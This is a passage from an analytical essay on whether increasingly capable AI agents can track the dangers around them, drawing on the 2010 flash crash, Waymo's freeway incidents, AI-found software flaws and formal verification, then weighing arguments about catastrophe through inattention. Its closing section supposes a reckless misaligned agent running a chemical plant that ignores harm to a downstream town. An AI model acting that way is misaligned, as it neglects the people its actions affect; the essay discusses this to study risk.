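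Delegation also takes skill. Xia's group tested a method in which the main agent gives parts of a search to other agents, which return only a summary of their findings. For Qwen3.5, it was the best of the seven methods compared, raising average accuracy across three sets of questions from 54% to 65%. It was the worst for the weaker GLM-4.7, though it still raised accuracy from 52% to 57.5%. The more capable model gained more from the same method, which is some evidence for the hopeful answer.

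### What doesn't get passed on

These methods let a system with small context windows process a very long text, but someone or something still chooses what reaches the main agent. An agent might ask a helper to list the payment dates in a contract. If the same page mentions that a warehouse contains explosives, the helper can answer perfectly without reporting it. The radiologists who missed a breast mass had a similarly narrow task, but they had the whole scan in front of them, while the main agent never sees the page.

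Keeping the originals lets an agent recover what a summary left out, but only if the agent looks for it. A summary that omits a danger may also omit anything that would prompt the agent to check the original. Ehrlich and Blackman say their system can recover any earlier message, but they can't guarantee that the agent will do so.

A danger can also be split between two documents. If two chemicals that explode together appear in different documents, helpers that read one document each will find nothing wrong. With 1,000 documents, giving every pair to a helper would take about 500 times as many calls as reading each document once. Asking every helper to list any chemicals and then comparing the lists with a program takes fewer calls and works very well, but only if someone has already thought to look for chemicals.

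### Fixed texts and growing worlds

More capable systems have been catching up with the load when the size of the text is fixed. OpenAI's scores on the eight-request test at around a million tokens rose from 37% to 74% and then to 96% in less than a year, while the conversations stayed the same length and contained the same number of similar requests. When one window is too small, the system can make further calls to cover more of the text. For tasks that treat each entry separately, a text ten times as long needs only about ten times as many calls. Capacity can overtake load in these conditions, as the ratio of the two would suggest.

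The tests were bound to allow this, because a document doesn't get longer or more complicated when a better model reads it, and its text doesn't change in response to the model's answer. The question also specifies what to look for, which removes much of the work of deciding what matters.

An agent's record of its own actions is closer to a load that grows with the agent. If each action adds 1,000 tokens, then 1,000 actions fill a million-token window, and an agent that works ten times as fast fills it in a tenth of the time. If the agent must also check whether any two of its actions conflict, its load grows even faster. In Xia's searches, the agents' records grew as they acted, but the websites didn't react to the agents, and no rivals competed with them.

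To test the doubtful answer directly, researchers would need to put agents of increasing ability into a shared environment, let their rivals improve too, and measure the share of important changes each agent missed. If that share fell as all the agents improved, capacity would be growing faster than load.

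## Records of trading algorithms, driverless cars and software security

Stock markets are fairly close to a shared environment in which rivals keep improving, because trading firms have spent decades buying faster computers to beat competitors doing the same. Driverless cars operate in an easier environment, since a road doesn't get busier when one car gets a better computer. In software security, better AI tools find more flaws, so software maintainers have more to deal with.

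### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated for months and published a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

The regulators traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company could have arranged one large sale or had a person manage the selling, but it chose a program. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded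 in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it was selling.

This rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy, but on that afternoon it often meant that fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth to each other. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Over the same period they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the market's volume. The regulators compared this back-and-forth trading to a game of hot potato.

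Traders raised the volume by passing contracts to one another, so the sell program sold faster. Suppose it sold 900 contracts in one minute and each changed hands 12 times, for a total volume of 10,800. The program would then sell 9% of that volume, or 972 contracts, in the next minute, even if nobody traded anything else.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped all trades in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still place, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

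The pause ended the fall in the E-mini, but it came too late for many people who owned individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' orders, including standing instructions to sell if the price dropped.

### Where the machines ran short

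The sell program could have read the price with almost no computation, but its instructions gave the price no weight. Like the agent that never checks the cellar, it would have acted the same way on a faster computer.

The fast traders probably did not lack processing power. Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade over four days, with the account that made it. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had on the previous three days. Slower traders who also bought and resold within the day did change their behaviour. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. These traders were unwilling or unable to risk more money, and a better view of the market would not necessarily have changed that.

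The New York Stock Exchange was clearly short of capacity. ForexLive (2010) reports that the exchange had record quotation traffic that day. For more than five minutes from 2:44, its quotations for 1,665 shares and funds reached the public 5 to 20 seconds late, or more. During a five-second delay, a program that makes a thousand decisions a second would have made 5,000 of them using old prices. Automated traders probably sent most of the traffic, so the exchange had more quotations to track as its customers' machines got faster.

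The seller, Waddell & Reed, disputed its part in the crash. In a statement reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said that its sale made up only about 1% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day and that the market normally absorbs such sales easily. Kirilenko's group also cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who argue that the E-mini's price may have stopped moving in its usual relation to the price of a fund that follows the same index. Investigators know the order of events to the second, but they can't measure how much each cause contributed because nobody can repeat the afternoon with a sell program that checks the price.

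The safeguard stopped trades that were about to push the price beyond a set range. It did not predict the crash or analyze its cause. The five-second pause, a very long time for a trading program, let buyers return before the price fell further. A single trader who paused for that long would only have missed five seconds of trading. A simple rule that slows everything down can therefore partly substitute for attention, as long as someone has the authority to impose it on all the machines at once.

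### Price spikes too brief for people

Many smaller crashes end before a person could react. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an early version of a study that the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues published in 2013, identified 18,520 extreme jumps and falls in stock prices between 2006 and 2011, an average of at least a dozen per trading day. Johnson's group counted only events that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They argue that the market changed abruptly from people and machines trading together to all-machine trading, in which falls lasting under 0.65 seconds and jumps under 0.95 seconds are common.

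They attribute the events to a kind of machine ecology, in which many competing programs respond to each other. Galla and Farmer's simulated players also produced sudden changes with no outside cause.

In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared such events in the US stock market across several years and found that liquidity plays the dominant role. Liquidity is how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price, and it depends on how many orders are waiting. For example, if sellers offer only 100 shares at $10 and the next offer is at $10.50, an order to buy 200 shares raises the price by 5%, whether a person or a program sent it.

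Both explanations could be partly right, because fast programs place many of the waiting orders and can all withdraw them at once. But they differ in how much an agent would have to track. If liquidity is the main cause, an agent can watch the number of waiting orders and ignore each rival's reasoning. If the cause is how particular programs interact, the agent has to learn about those programs, and it has more to track as they grow in number and variety. Henrichs's group found a general pattern in how the events unfold and common patterns in how prices recover, which gives the simpler approach some support, though knowing that a market is fragile isn't enough to predict exactly when it will fail.

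A faster machine could act within half a second when a person couldn't, but its owner would keep that advantage only until rivals bought one too, as with the two shops' pricing programs. Most of the programs in these studies were probably much simpler than current AI agents. Agents that understood markets better might avoid the sell program's mistake, but if many of them ran on the same model, they might all withdraw their orders at the same moment.

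### A driver that doesn't tire

A driverless car doesn't get sleepy or look at a phone, and its sensors cover every direction at once. If continuous attention prevents accidents, such cars should crash less often than human drivers.

The largest record comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports Waymo's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

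Waymo made this comparison itself by estimating how many crashes comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Together with the 82% reduction, this implies that the cars had about 185 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,026. The result depends on which drivers and roads Waymo treats as comparable.

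An outside study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026) complained in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The two comparisons cover different distances and may count crashes differently, but both show a large difference.

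Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a car on the road today may behave differently from the ones that drove many of those miles. Remote staff can also help when a car gets into difficulty, so the record reflects the work of people as well as machines.

Better attention is a likely reason for the difference, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of other causes. A driverless car that never speeds and can't be drunk would have fewer crashes than the average human driver, even if it noticed no more than a sober person does. The record also provides little evidence about very rare accidents. If a type of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as about one per 90 million miles, because at that rate there would be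 about a 5% chance of seeing none.

### The closed freeway

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break (slowing or holding back the traffic behind them).

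Sataua reports that similar incidents had led to restrictions in May. Waymo made corrections and began gradually returning to freeways in late July, but the cars kept entering construction zones. The company says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It has paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but still provides more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

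The incident with the patrol cars looks like a failure of understanding. The driverless car steered around them, so it had almost certainly detected them, but it apparently treated them as slow traffic rather than as a signal to stay behind. More sensors or more frequent readings would not have helped it understand that signal.

The construction closures are harder to interpret. Cones and signs are easy to see, and a momentary lapse would probably affect only one car. Three cars made the same mistake on the same day, and others had made similar ones in spring, so the fault was probably consistent. In the terms Hägele's group used, it looks like bias instead of variance. But inattention can also be consistent, if the software gives some kind of sign too little weight every time. Investigators would need the cars' internal records to check whether the software had registered the closure and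 then drawn the wrong conclusion.

If driverless cars process too little of the scene, a faster computer should help. If they misinterpret it, they need better training, perhaps with examples of road closures that no earlier car has encountered. More computing power could still help indirectly, because a larger model might interpret the scene better.

If one driverless car in a fleet drives into a road closure, other cars running the same software will tend to repeat the error, whereas after one person makes that mistake, the next driver may well notice the cones. But once engineers find a correction that works, they can install it in every car.

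In city driving, capacity has probably largely caught up with load. The car mostly has to track what is near it, and the number of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians doesn't grow when Waymo installs a better chip. Engineers have also spent years working out what matters on a road. The freeway incidents happened where the ordinary rules had been suspended and the car had to work out which new ones applied.

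### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Better AI has made software maintainers busier. Publicly reported security flaws usually get an entry in a standard catalogue called CVE. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks these entries, counted 93,450 published in 2026 by early November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. These counts don't show how much of the increase came from AI. VulnCheck calls AI an effective tool for finding flaws, but it traced only 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

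Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures about one part of this work. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and lists some of the results in a public ledger. VulnCheck compared two versions of it:

| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
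|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks the total grew by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed grew by 15. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 of the public entries remained after Anthropic set aside duplicate and withdrawn findings. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers and was still preparing to report 193. The other 217, about 4%, had been fixed.

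The real gap is smaller than this suggests. On its dashboard for the same date, Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 flaws that it has disclosed and 629, about 12%, that it knows maintainers have patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures, accepts part of the criticism but notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without appearing in the ledger. Some duplicates may also be flaws that somebody else has already fixed.

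Many findings also turn out to be minor or wrong. Anthropic reports that in an early check of 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, reviewers, most of them at outside security firms, confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. Results for individual projects can be much worse. For example, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that Stenberg had analysed, 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity. Maintainers have to read false reports before rejecting them, which takes up their attention too.

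Human review is the bottleneck in this system. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything at once, and it offers a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. These measures reduce Anthropic's backlog partly by shifting review work to the maintainers.

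AI adds to defenders' load even though the flaws it finds were already in the software, because a flaw was safer to ignore when nobody knew how to find it. Once attackers have similar tools, the same flaw needs attention. A patch can also help attackers, because it reveals what was wrong before all users have installed it. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a freely downloadable model called GLM 5.3 used such patches to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders who could once take weeks to distribute a fix may therefore need to track its distribution much more closely.

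Even if attackers exploit the same share of recorded flaws as before, defenders face more exploited flaws when the total grows. If the share were 1% in both years, attackers would exploit about 480 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 930 of those recorded in 2026 by early November. Defenders also have to look through nearly twice as many entries to find the ones that matter.

Defenders have much more work, but the available figures do not yet show an obvious increase in harm to the public. VulnCheck knew of only two exploited flaws among the 442 catalogue entries that it credits to Anthropic, although attackers have had little time to use the newest ones. In surveys described in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably rise between June and September 2026.

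### Proofs that shorten the list

An agent can also reduce how much it has to monitor by making something safe enough to ignore. Formal verification does this for software. A person or program writes a mathematical proof that the code has a certain property, and a computer checks every step.

Ordinary testing can't cover every case. An input of just 10 bytes has 2⁸⁰ possible values, or about 10²⁴, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 38 million years. A proof covers them all at once, because it establishes what the code does with any input. But writing such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects had them.

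Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make them fail. The work turned such tests into statements about every input up to a set size. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

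EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs will finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. Each program feeds data into part of a library. The proofs apply to the compiled code running in a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system.

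The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each test program, far more than anyone will read. A much smaller program can check them, so a person only needs to understand what each proof establishes and trust the checker and the model of the computer. This leaves people with less to watch, even though AI has added an enormous amount of text.

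A proof guarantees only what it states. A library proven never to crash may still send a customer's records to the wrong address. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but it follows from what a proof is. For instance, if the model of the processor leaves out a fault that real chips have, the checker will accept the proof, but the program may still fail. Developers must also redo at least some of the verification when they change the code.

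Verification therefore works best on dangers that someone can state precisely. Memory errors are a good example, because they are easy to define and attackers often use them. If AI can prove that most of the important software has none, defenders could stop searching for thousands of individual memory errors. They would still have to think of the dangers that nobody has written down.

### The people in each system

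People took part in all three systems, which can make the machines look better or worse than they are. Waymo's remote staff help its cars out of difficulties, so its record may overstate what the cars could do alone. Human reviewers and maintainers slow the handling of security flaws, so the ledger may understate how well AI could keep up if it also checked the reports and wrote the patches. In the flash crash, a person chose to use a program that ignored price, and other people had designed the safeguard that stopped the fall.

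Comparisons like Waymo's estimate of what human drivers would have done are also scarce. Nobody has a similar estimate of how many software flaws researchers would have recorded in 2026 without AI, or how many attacks would have succeeded if maintainers had patched everything Anthropic reported. To collect better evidence, companies could, for example, give AI help with patching to a random half of the projects that want it and compare how many serious flaws remain open in each half.

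### More agents on the same hardware

In November 2026, Li estimated for Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw calculating speed had risen 2.6-fold. The two can differ because how fast a chip runs a model also depends on other things, such as how quickly it can fetch data from memory.

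*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents could run on the hardware made from 2025 to 2027. If that hardware ran the most capable models day and night, it could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, it could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. For comparison, about 100 million people in the United States have jobs that mainly involve handling information.

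This growth can increase both an agent's capacity and its load, because the chips that let one agent think more also run the other agents it may have to track. Suppose 100 agents share the hardware equally, and each has to follow what the others do. A year later there is 4.6 times as much hardware. If operators use it to run 460 similar agents, each has the same capacity as before but about 4.6 times as much to follow. If they keep 100 agents and give each 4.6 times the capacity, each agent's 99 rivals also do 4.6 times as much, so it keeps up no better than before.

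In this example, an agent can keep up better only if its share of the hardware grows, regardless of the total. It does worse if it also has to track how the other agents affect each other, because the number of pairs of agents grows faster than the number of agents.

Most agents will not need to keep track of most others. An agent that forecasts river levels or looks for tumours in scans can use nearly all of its extra capacity to do the job better. The example applies most closely to markets, computer security and other areas where agents compete directly.

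Operators may also choose not to use new capacity to watch for danger. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for the text AI models process and produce is growing much faster than the hardware's ability to supply it. While that lasts, every extra check an agent makes on its surroundings uses computing time that its operator could sell to a customer.

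## Arguments about whether a very capable agent could cause a catastrophe through inattention

The trading programs and driverless cars in these records could do only limited harm. Nobody can safely test whether an agent powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe would notice the danger in time, so both sides have to rely on arguments.

### The argument from competence

The hopeful answer depends on an argument from competence. In its strongest form, it has four premises:

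1. An agent can cause a catastrophe only if it can carry out very difficult projects, and to do that it must be good at modelling the consequences of its actions.
2. An agent that models consequences well also knows where its models are weak.
3. Where its models are weak and the stakes are high, it can wait, run tests, keep safety margins or choose actions it can reverse. These precautions work even against dangers it hasn't tracked individually.
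4. It has good reason to take them, because a catastrophe would ruin almost any plan.

If all four are true, a powerful agent can avoid disaster without tracking everything. A mountaineer can't predict when an avalanche will start, but can stay off steep slopes after heavy snow. Proofs about the limits of prediction don't refute this argument, because they show only that the agent will be uncertain, and an uncertain agent can still be careful.

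### Power and foresight

An agent can cause enormous effects without understanding them. The sell program in the flash crash, for example, didn't check the price. A far more capable agent might understand biochemistry well enough to design a microbe that eats plastic waste, but still be unable to predict what the microbe would do to the oceans over fifty years. Extra intelligence may help much more with designing the microbe than with predicting its effects.

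AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games to show how this can happen. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so being cleverer doesn't help. In chess, there is a lot of room to improve on the best human players, and computers have been beating them since 1997. In pinball, chaos stops even the cleverest player from planning more than a few bounces ahead. If designing a technology is like chess and predicting its long-term effects is like pinball, agents will gain power faster than foresight.

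The researchers Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters more for short-term goals than for long-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains in chaotic settings, but doubts that the gains are close to zero. The Swedish data might just mean that chief executives need other qualities too, such as charisma.

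Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), agrees that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are near them. In one large forecasting tournament, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala also describes a professor who forecast fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. This is good evidence for the hopeful answer, because it suggests that a much better forecast may require tracking only slightly more things.

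The same forecasters showed no ability to predict rare shocks such as the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, but they did much better at predicting how governments would respond afterwards. An agent deciding whether to act is closer to predicting a response than to predicting a shock, since it knows what it is about to do and has to predict only what follows. However, the forecasters could draw on many earlier examples of governments responding to threats, while an agent releasing the first microbe of its kind would have no comparable examples.

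Some writers expect AI systems to have very uneven abilities. *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, gives the example of the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose wild conspiracy theories didn't affect his chess, and concludes that an AI system would probably be bad at conquering the planet. The same unevenness would make accidents more likely if the system were brilliant at engineering and poor at judging side effects. One reply is that developers will probably train AI systems in strategic planning and running large organisations, which should improve their judgement. But that training would teach an agent to foresee the effects its trainers graded, which might not include harm to outsiders.

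### Learning without failing

In 2025 one writer argued that even a superintelligent AI will make mistakes. Knowing facts about a task isn't enough to do it, and an agent learns how by trying and sometimes failing. There is always a harder problem, so an ambitious agent will keep working near the limit of its abilities and will find it hard to judge where that limit is. The writer thinks this makes superintelligence more dangerous, because an agent experimenting with very advanced physics might kill everyone by accident, and people wouldn't understand the work well enough to spot the error.

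One reader replied that people make high-level mistakes too, such as the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and are still vastly superior to chimpanzees in any conflict. This shows that a fallible agent can be powerful, which the writer never denied, but it doesn't show that the agent's mistakes are harmless. For example, a camper who accidentally starts a forest fire can kill chimpanzees without any conflict.

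The same reader made a better point, that existing data may contain a lot of practical knowledge nobody has extracted yet. An agent that could think for the equivalent of a thousand years might use it to do something new correctly the first time. The writer accepted that facts reduce the number of failures an agent needs to learn from, but expected them to help little with something radically new.

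Another reader thought mistakes would almost disappear above a certain level of intelligence, because the agent could simulate its actions before taking them. It would first fit a detailed simulation to the data, then build a model that imitates the simulation with less computation. It could work up from atoms to molecules, cells, people and the whole world. It would need few measurements, because so many of the simulation's parts are identical.

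An atom-by-atom simulation could reveal dangers that nobody had listed. If it followed the atoms correctly, it would show two chemicals exploding even if the agent had never thought to ask about explosions. This is probably the best reply to the worry about incomplete lists. But a gram of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules, so an agent can't simulate much of the world at this level. It has to replace most of the atoms with simpler models, which leave out whatever seemed unimportant when the agent built them.

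People are especially hard to simulate. AI Impacts argues that parts of the brain are chaotic, and that even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original's activity within about a second. General patterns of behaviour may still be predictable. The reader who proposed simulation also conceded that an agent can't simulate a smarter AI without in effect building it. Fully simulating even one equally capable rival at full speed would take all of the agent's capacity.

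In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand their trials only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever AI has to learn through experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy.

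This limits how quickly an agent can safely improve its performance, however fast it thinks. The danger comes when an agent can act on a large scale before it has had time to learn on a small one, so the limit doesn't mean that a patient agent must cause a disaster.

### Knowing where the models are weak

An agent can wait or run a test only if it realises it might be wrong. In an online discussion of early AI systems powerful enough to transform the world, one researcher argued that overconfidence could be disastrous even in systems with good goals. Such a system might build a more powerful successor, wrongly believing it knew how to make the successor safe.

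A critic objected that any agent clever enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct it, which only requires lowering its confidence. If events that an agent rates as 90% likely happen 70% of the time, a hundred such forecasts are enough to reveal the overconfidence, and the agent can then say 70% instead.

When another participant disagreed, the critic added that it would be very surprising if an otherwise very competent agent failed to learn such a simple lesson after several mistakes. The critic accepted that agents might predict poorly on subjects where they had little data.

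The other participant replied that the first dangerous AI systems might need many more examples than a person to learn the same lesson, and so might be much worse at learning from their mistakes. This participant guessed that the chance was "Maybe 30%" for systems able to do things like build a more capable successor, carry out major biological engineering or cover the Sahara with solar panels.

The critic is probably right about agents that are overconfident about everything. But there is very little data on catastrophes. Suppose an agent thinks each of its projects has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the true chance is one in a thousand. After 500 projects, there is still about a 61% chance that it has seen no catastrophe, and such a record would seem to confirm its estimate. A sensible agent would also study near misses, which are more common, but this works only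 for dangers that produce near misses, and only if the agent recognises them.

Training could add to the problem by making a model overconfident. When developers reward a model for a successful attempt, they may reinforce everything it did in that attempt, including its lucky guesses. However, an overconfident agent's plans would often fail, so people might see smaller accidents before a large one.

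One participant also described how an agent could be wrong through inattention. The agent could check its accuracy on any type of question by comparing old forecasts with results, but this takes effort, so it probably won't check most types. A change in the world may then suddenly make one of the unchecked types important.

### Errors that nobody can predict

People sometimes reply to such worries with the idea of *epistemic efficiency*. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors in advance. A superintelligent AI might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you shouldn't expect it to guess 10% too high, because the AI could use any reasoning that led you to expect this to correct its estimate. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the website *If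 Anyone Builds It*, similarly advises people to assume that a much smarter agent may also see any flaw they see.

Share prices are the usual example. Hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over the next month, but prices can still be badly wrong, and they sometimes fall sharply when traders find out.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 projects, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and estimates each chance correctly. There is still a 63% chance that at least one project ends in catastrophe. An efficient agent that cared about this would reduce the risk or attempt fewer projects, but efficiency in Arbital's sense requires only that people can't predict any bias in its estimates.

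The market example also shows when efficiency is likely to fail. Traders correct a wrong price because they can profit from it. Arbital points out that a company can keep making a mistake for years, even when many investors know about it, because they can't profit from correcting it. The company's share price often jumps when it corrects the mistake. An agent that gains nothing from estimating some harm correctly may similarly leave a large error in its estimate, and an ordinary person who cares about that harm might spot it.

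An Arbital reader offered a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. According to the proof, the agent would correct any bias it knew about and would be better than people at predicting its own errors, so people could never predict an error it had missed. This assumes that the agent has looked for its errors on the question, but an agent could be better than people at finding errors without having looked for them.

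### Waiting while rivals act

The reader who proposed simulation also argued that a wise superintelligence would be in no hurry. If the universe lasts another trillion years, a delay of a thousand years uses only a billionth of the time available, which is very little to give up to avoid a disaster. This argument is convincing for an agent that cares equally about the whole future and has no competitors, but an agent that manages this quarter's profits has no reason to wait that long.

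Rivals reduce the safety benefit of waiting and give an agent more to lose by it. Suppose an agent could launch a new technology today with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or spend a year on tests and reduce the risk of its own launch to 0.1%. Suppose also that only the first launch by anyone is risky. If there is a 90% chance that a careless rival will launch during that year, also with a 2% risk, waiting reduces the overall risk only to 1.81%. The careful agent will probably also lose whatever it hoped to gain by being first.

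The danger also grows with the number of agents that can act alone. If ten agents independently consider the same hazardous project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will go ahead. But copies of the same model would tend to make the same decision, so the chance that any of them went ahead could be closer to 5%.

Competition also puts pressure on safety margins. When a driver leaves a long gap on a busy motorway, another car often moves into it. A company that keeps spare capacity for emergencies may lose customers to a cheaper competitor that doesn't. Agents could agree to keep the same margins, or an authority could impose them on everyone, as the Chicago exchange did when it stopped trading for five seconds. An agent with a big enough lead could also wait without falling behind, but only while the lead lasted.

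Participants in the overconfidence discussion worried that an AI system might correctly conclude that its developer should slow down, and that the developer would then retrain it to carry on. In that case the agent's competence wouldn't prevent an accident, because the developer would decide whether to continue.

Waiting also isn't always possible. An agent that already runs a power grid has to keep balancing supply and demand while it thinks, and doing nothing could cause a blackout.

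### Margins against a danger that is not on the list

Some precautions work without a complete list of dangers. An engineer who designs a floor to hold three times the expected weight doesn't have to predict whether the extra weight will come from a piano or a crowd. But a safety margin protects only against dangers that act through the quantity it covers, in this case weight, so the stronger floor gives no protection against a gas leak.

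A more general precaution is to stop whenever something looks wrong, which can protect against dangers that nobody has listed. Sotala retells the story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire. This made the lieutenant uneasy enough to order everyone out, without knowing that the house had a basement. The floor then collapsed into the main fire below.

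A capable agent could do this on a much larger scale. Sotala suggests that it could run many streams of attention at once, with a supervising stream to divide resources among them. Some streams could be dedicated to comparing events with the agent's expectations. This is a good reason to think that an agent can protect itself against many unlisted dangers, provided they give some early sign in something the agent is watching and leave time to retreat. But the lieutenant also knew from experience what an ordinary kitchen fire was like, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may have no clear expectations to compare events with.

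Tests can also miss the danger if they leave out the same things the agent overlooks. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool the company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which often meant the doctor had diagnosed it. More tests on the same records would have repeated the error. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* makes the general point that some features of a domain will be missing from the training data, however thorough the training.

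Starting small limits the damage from a danger the agent has not listed, if that danger stays small. An agent that tries a new traffic system in one town can cause trouble only in and around that town. An agent that releases a microbe that spreads may have no later chance to change course. An agent that tries to choose reversible actions therefore has to know which ones are reversible, and it can be wrong about that for the same reasons it can be wrong about anything else.

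### The indifferent agent and the overloaded agent

The arguments so far assume that the agent wants to avoid the catastrophe. A reckless misaligned agent, which doesn't seek power but gives too little weight to the harm it may cause, could have plenty of attention and still not check for that harm. Suppose such an agent runs a chemical plant and cares only about output. It could work out in a second what the plant's waste will do to a town downstream, but it has no reason to, because the answer wouldn't change any of its decisions. As in the theory of rational inattention, it would use any extra capacity to improve output.

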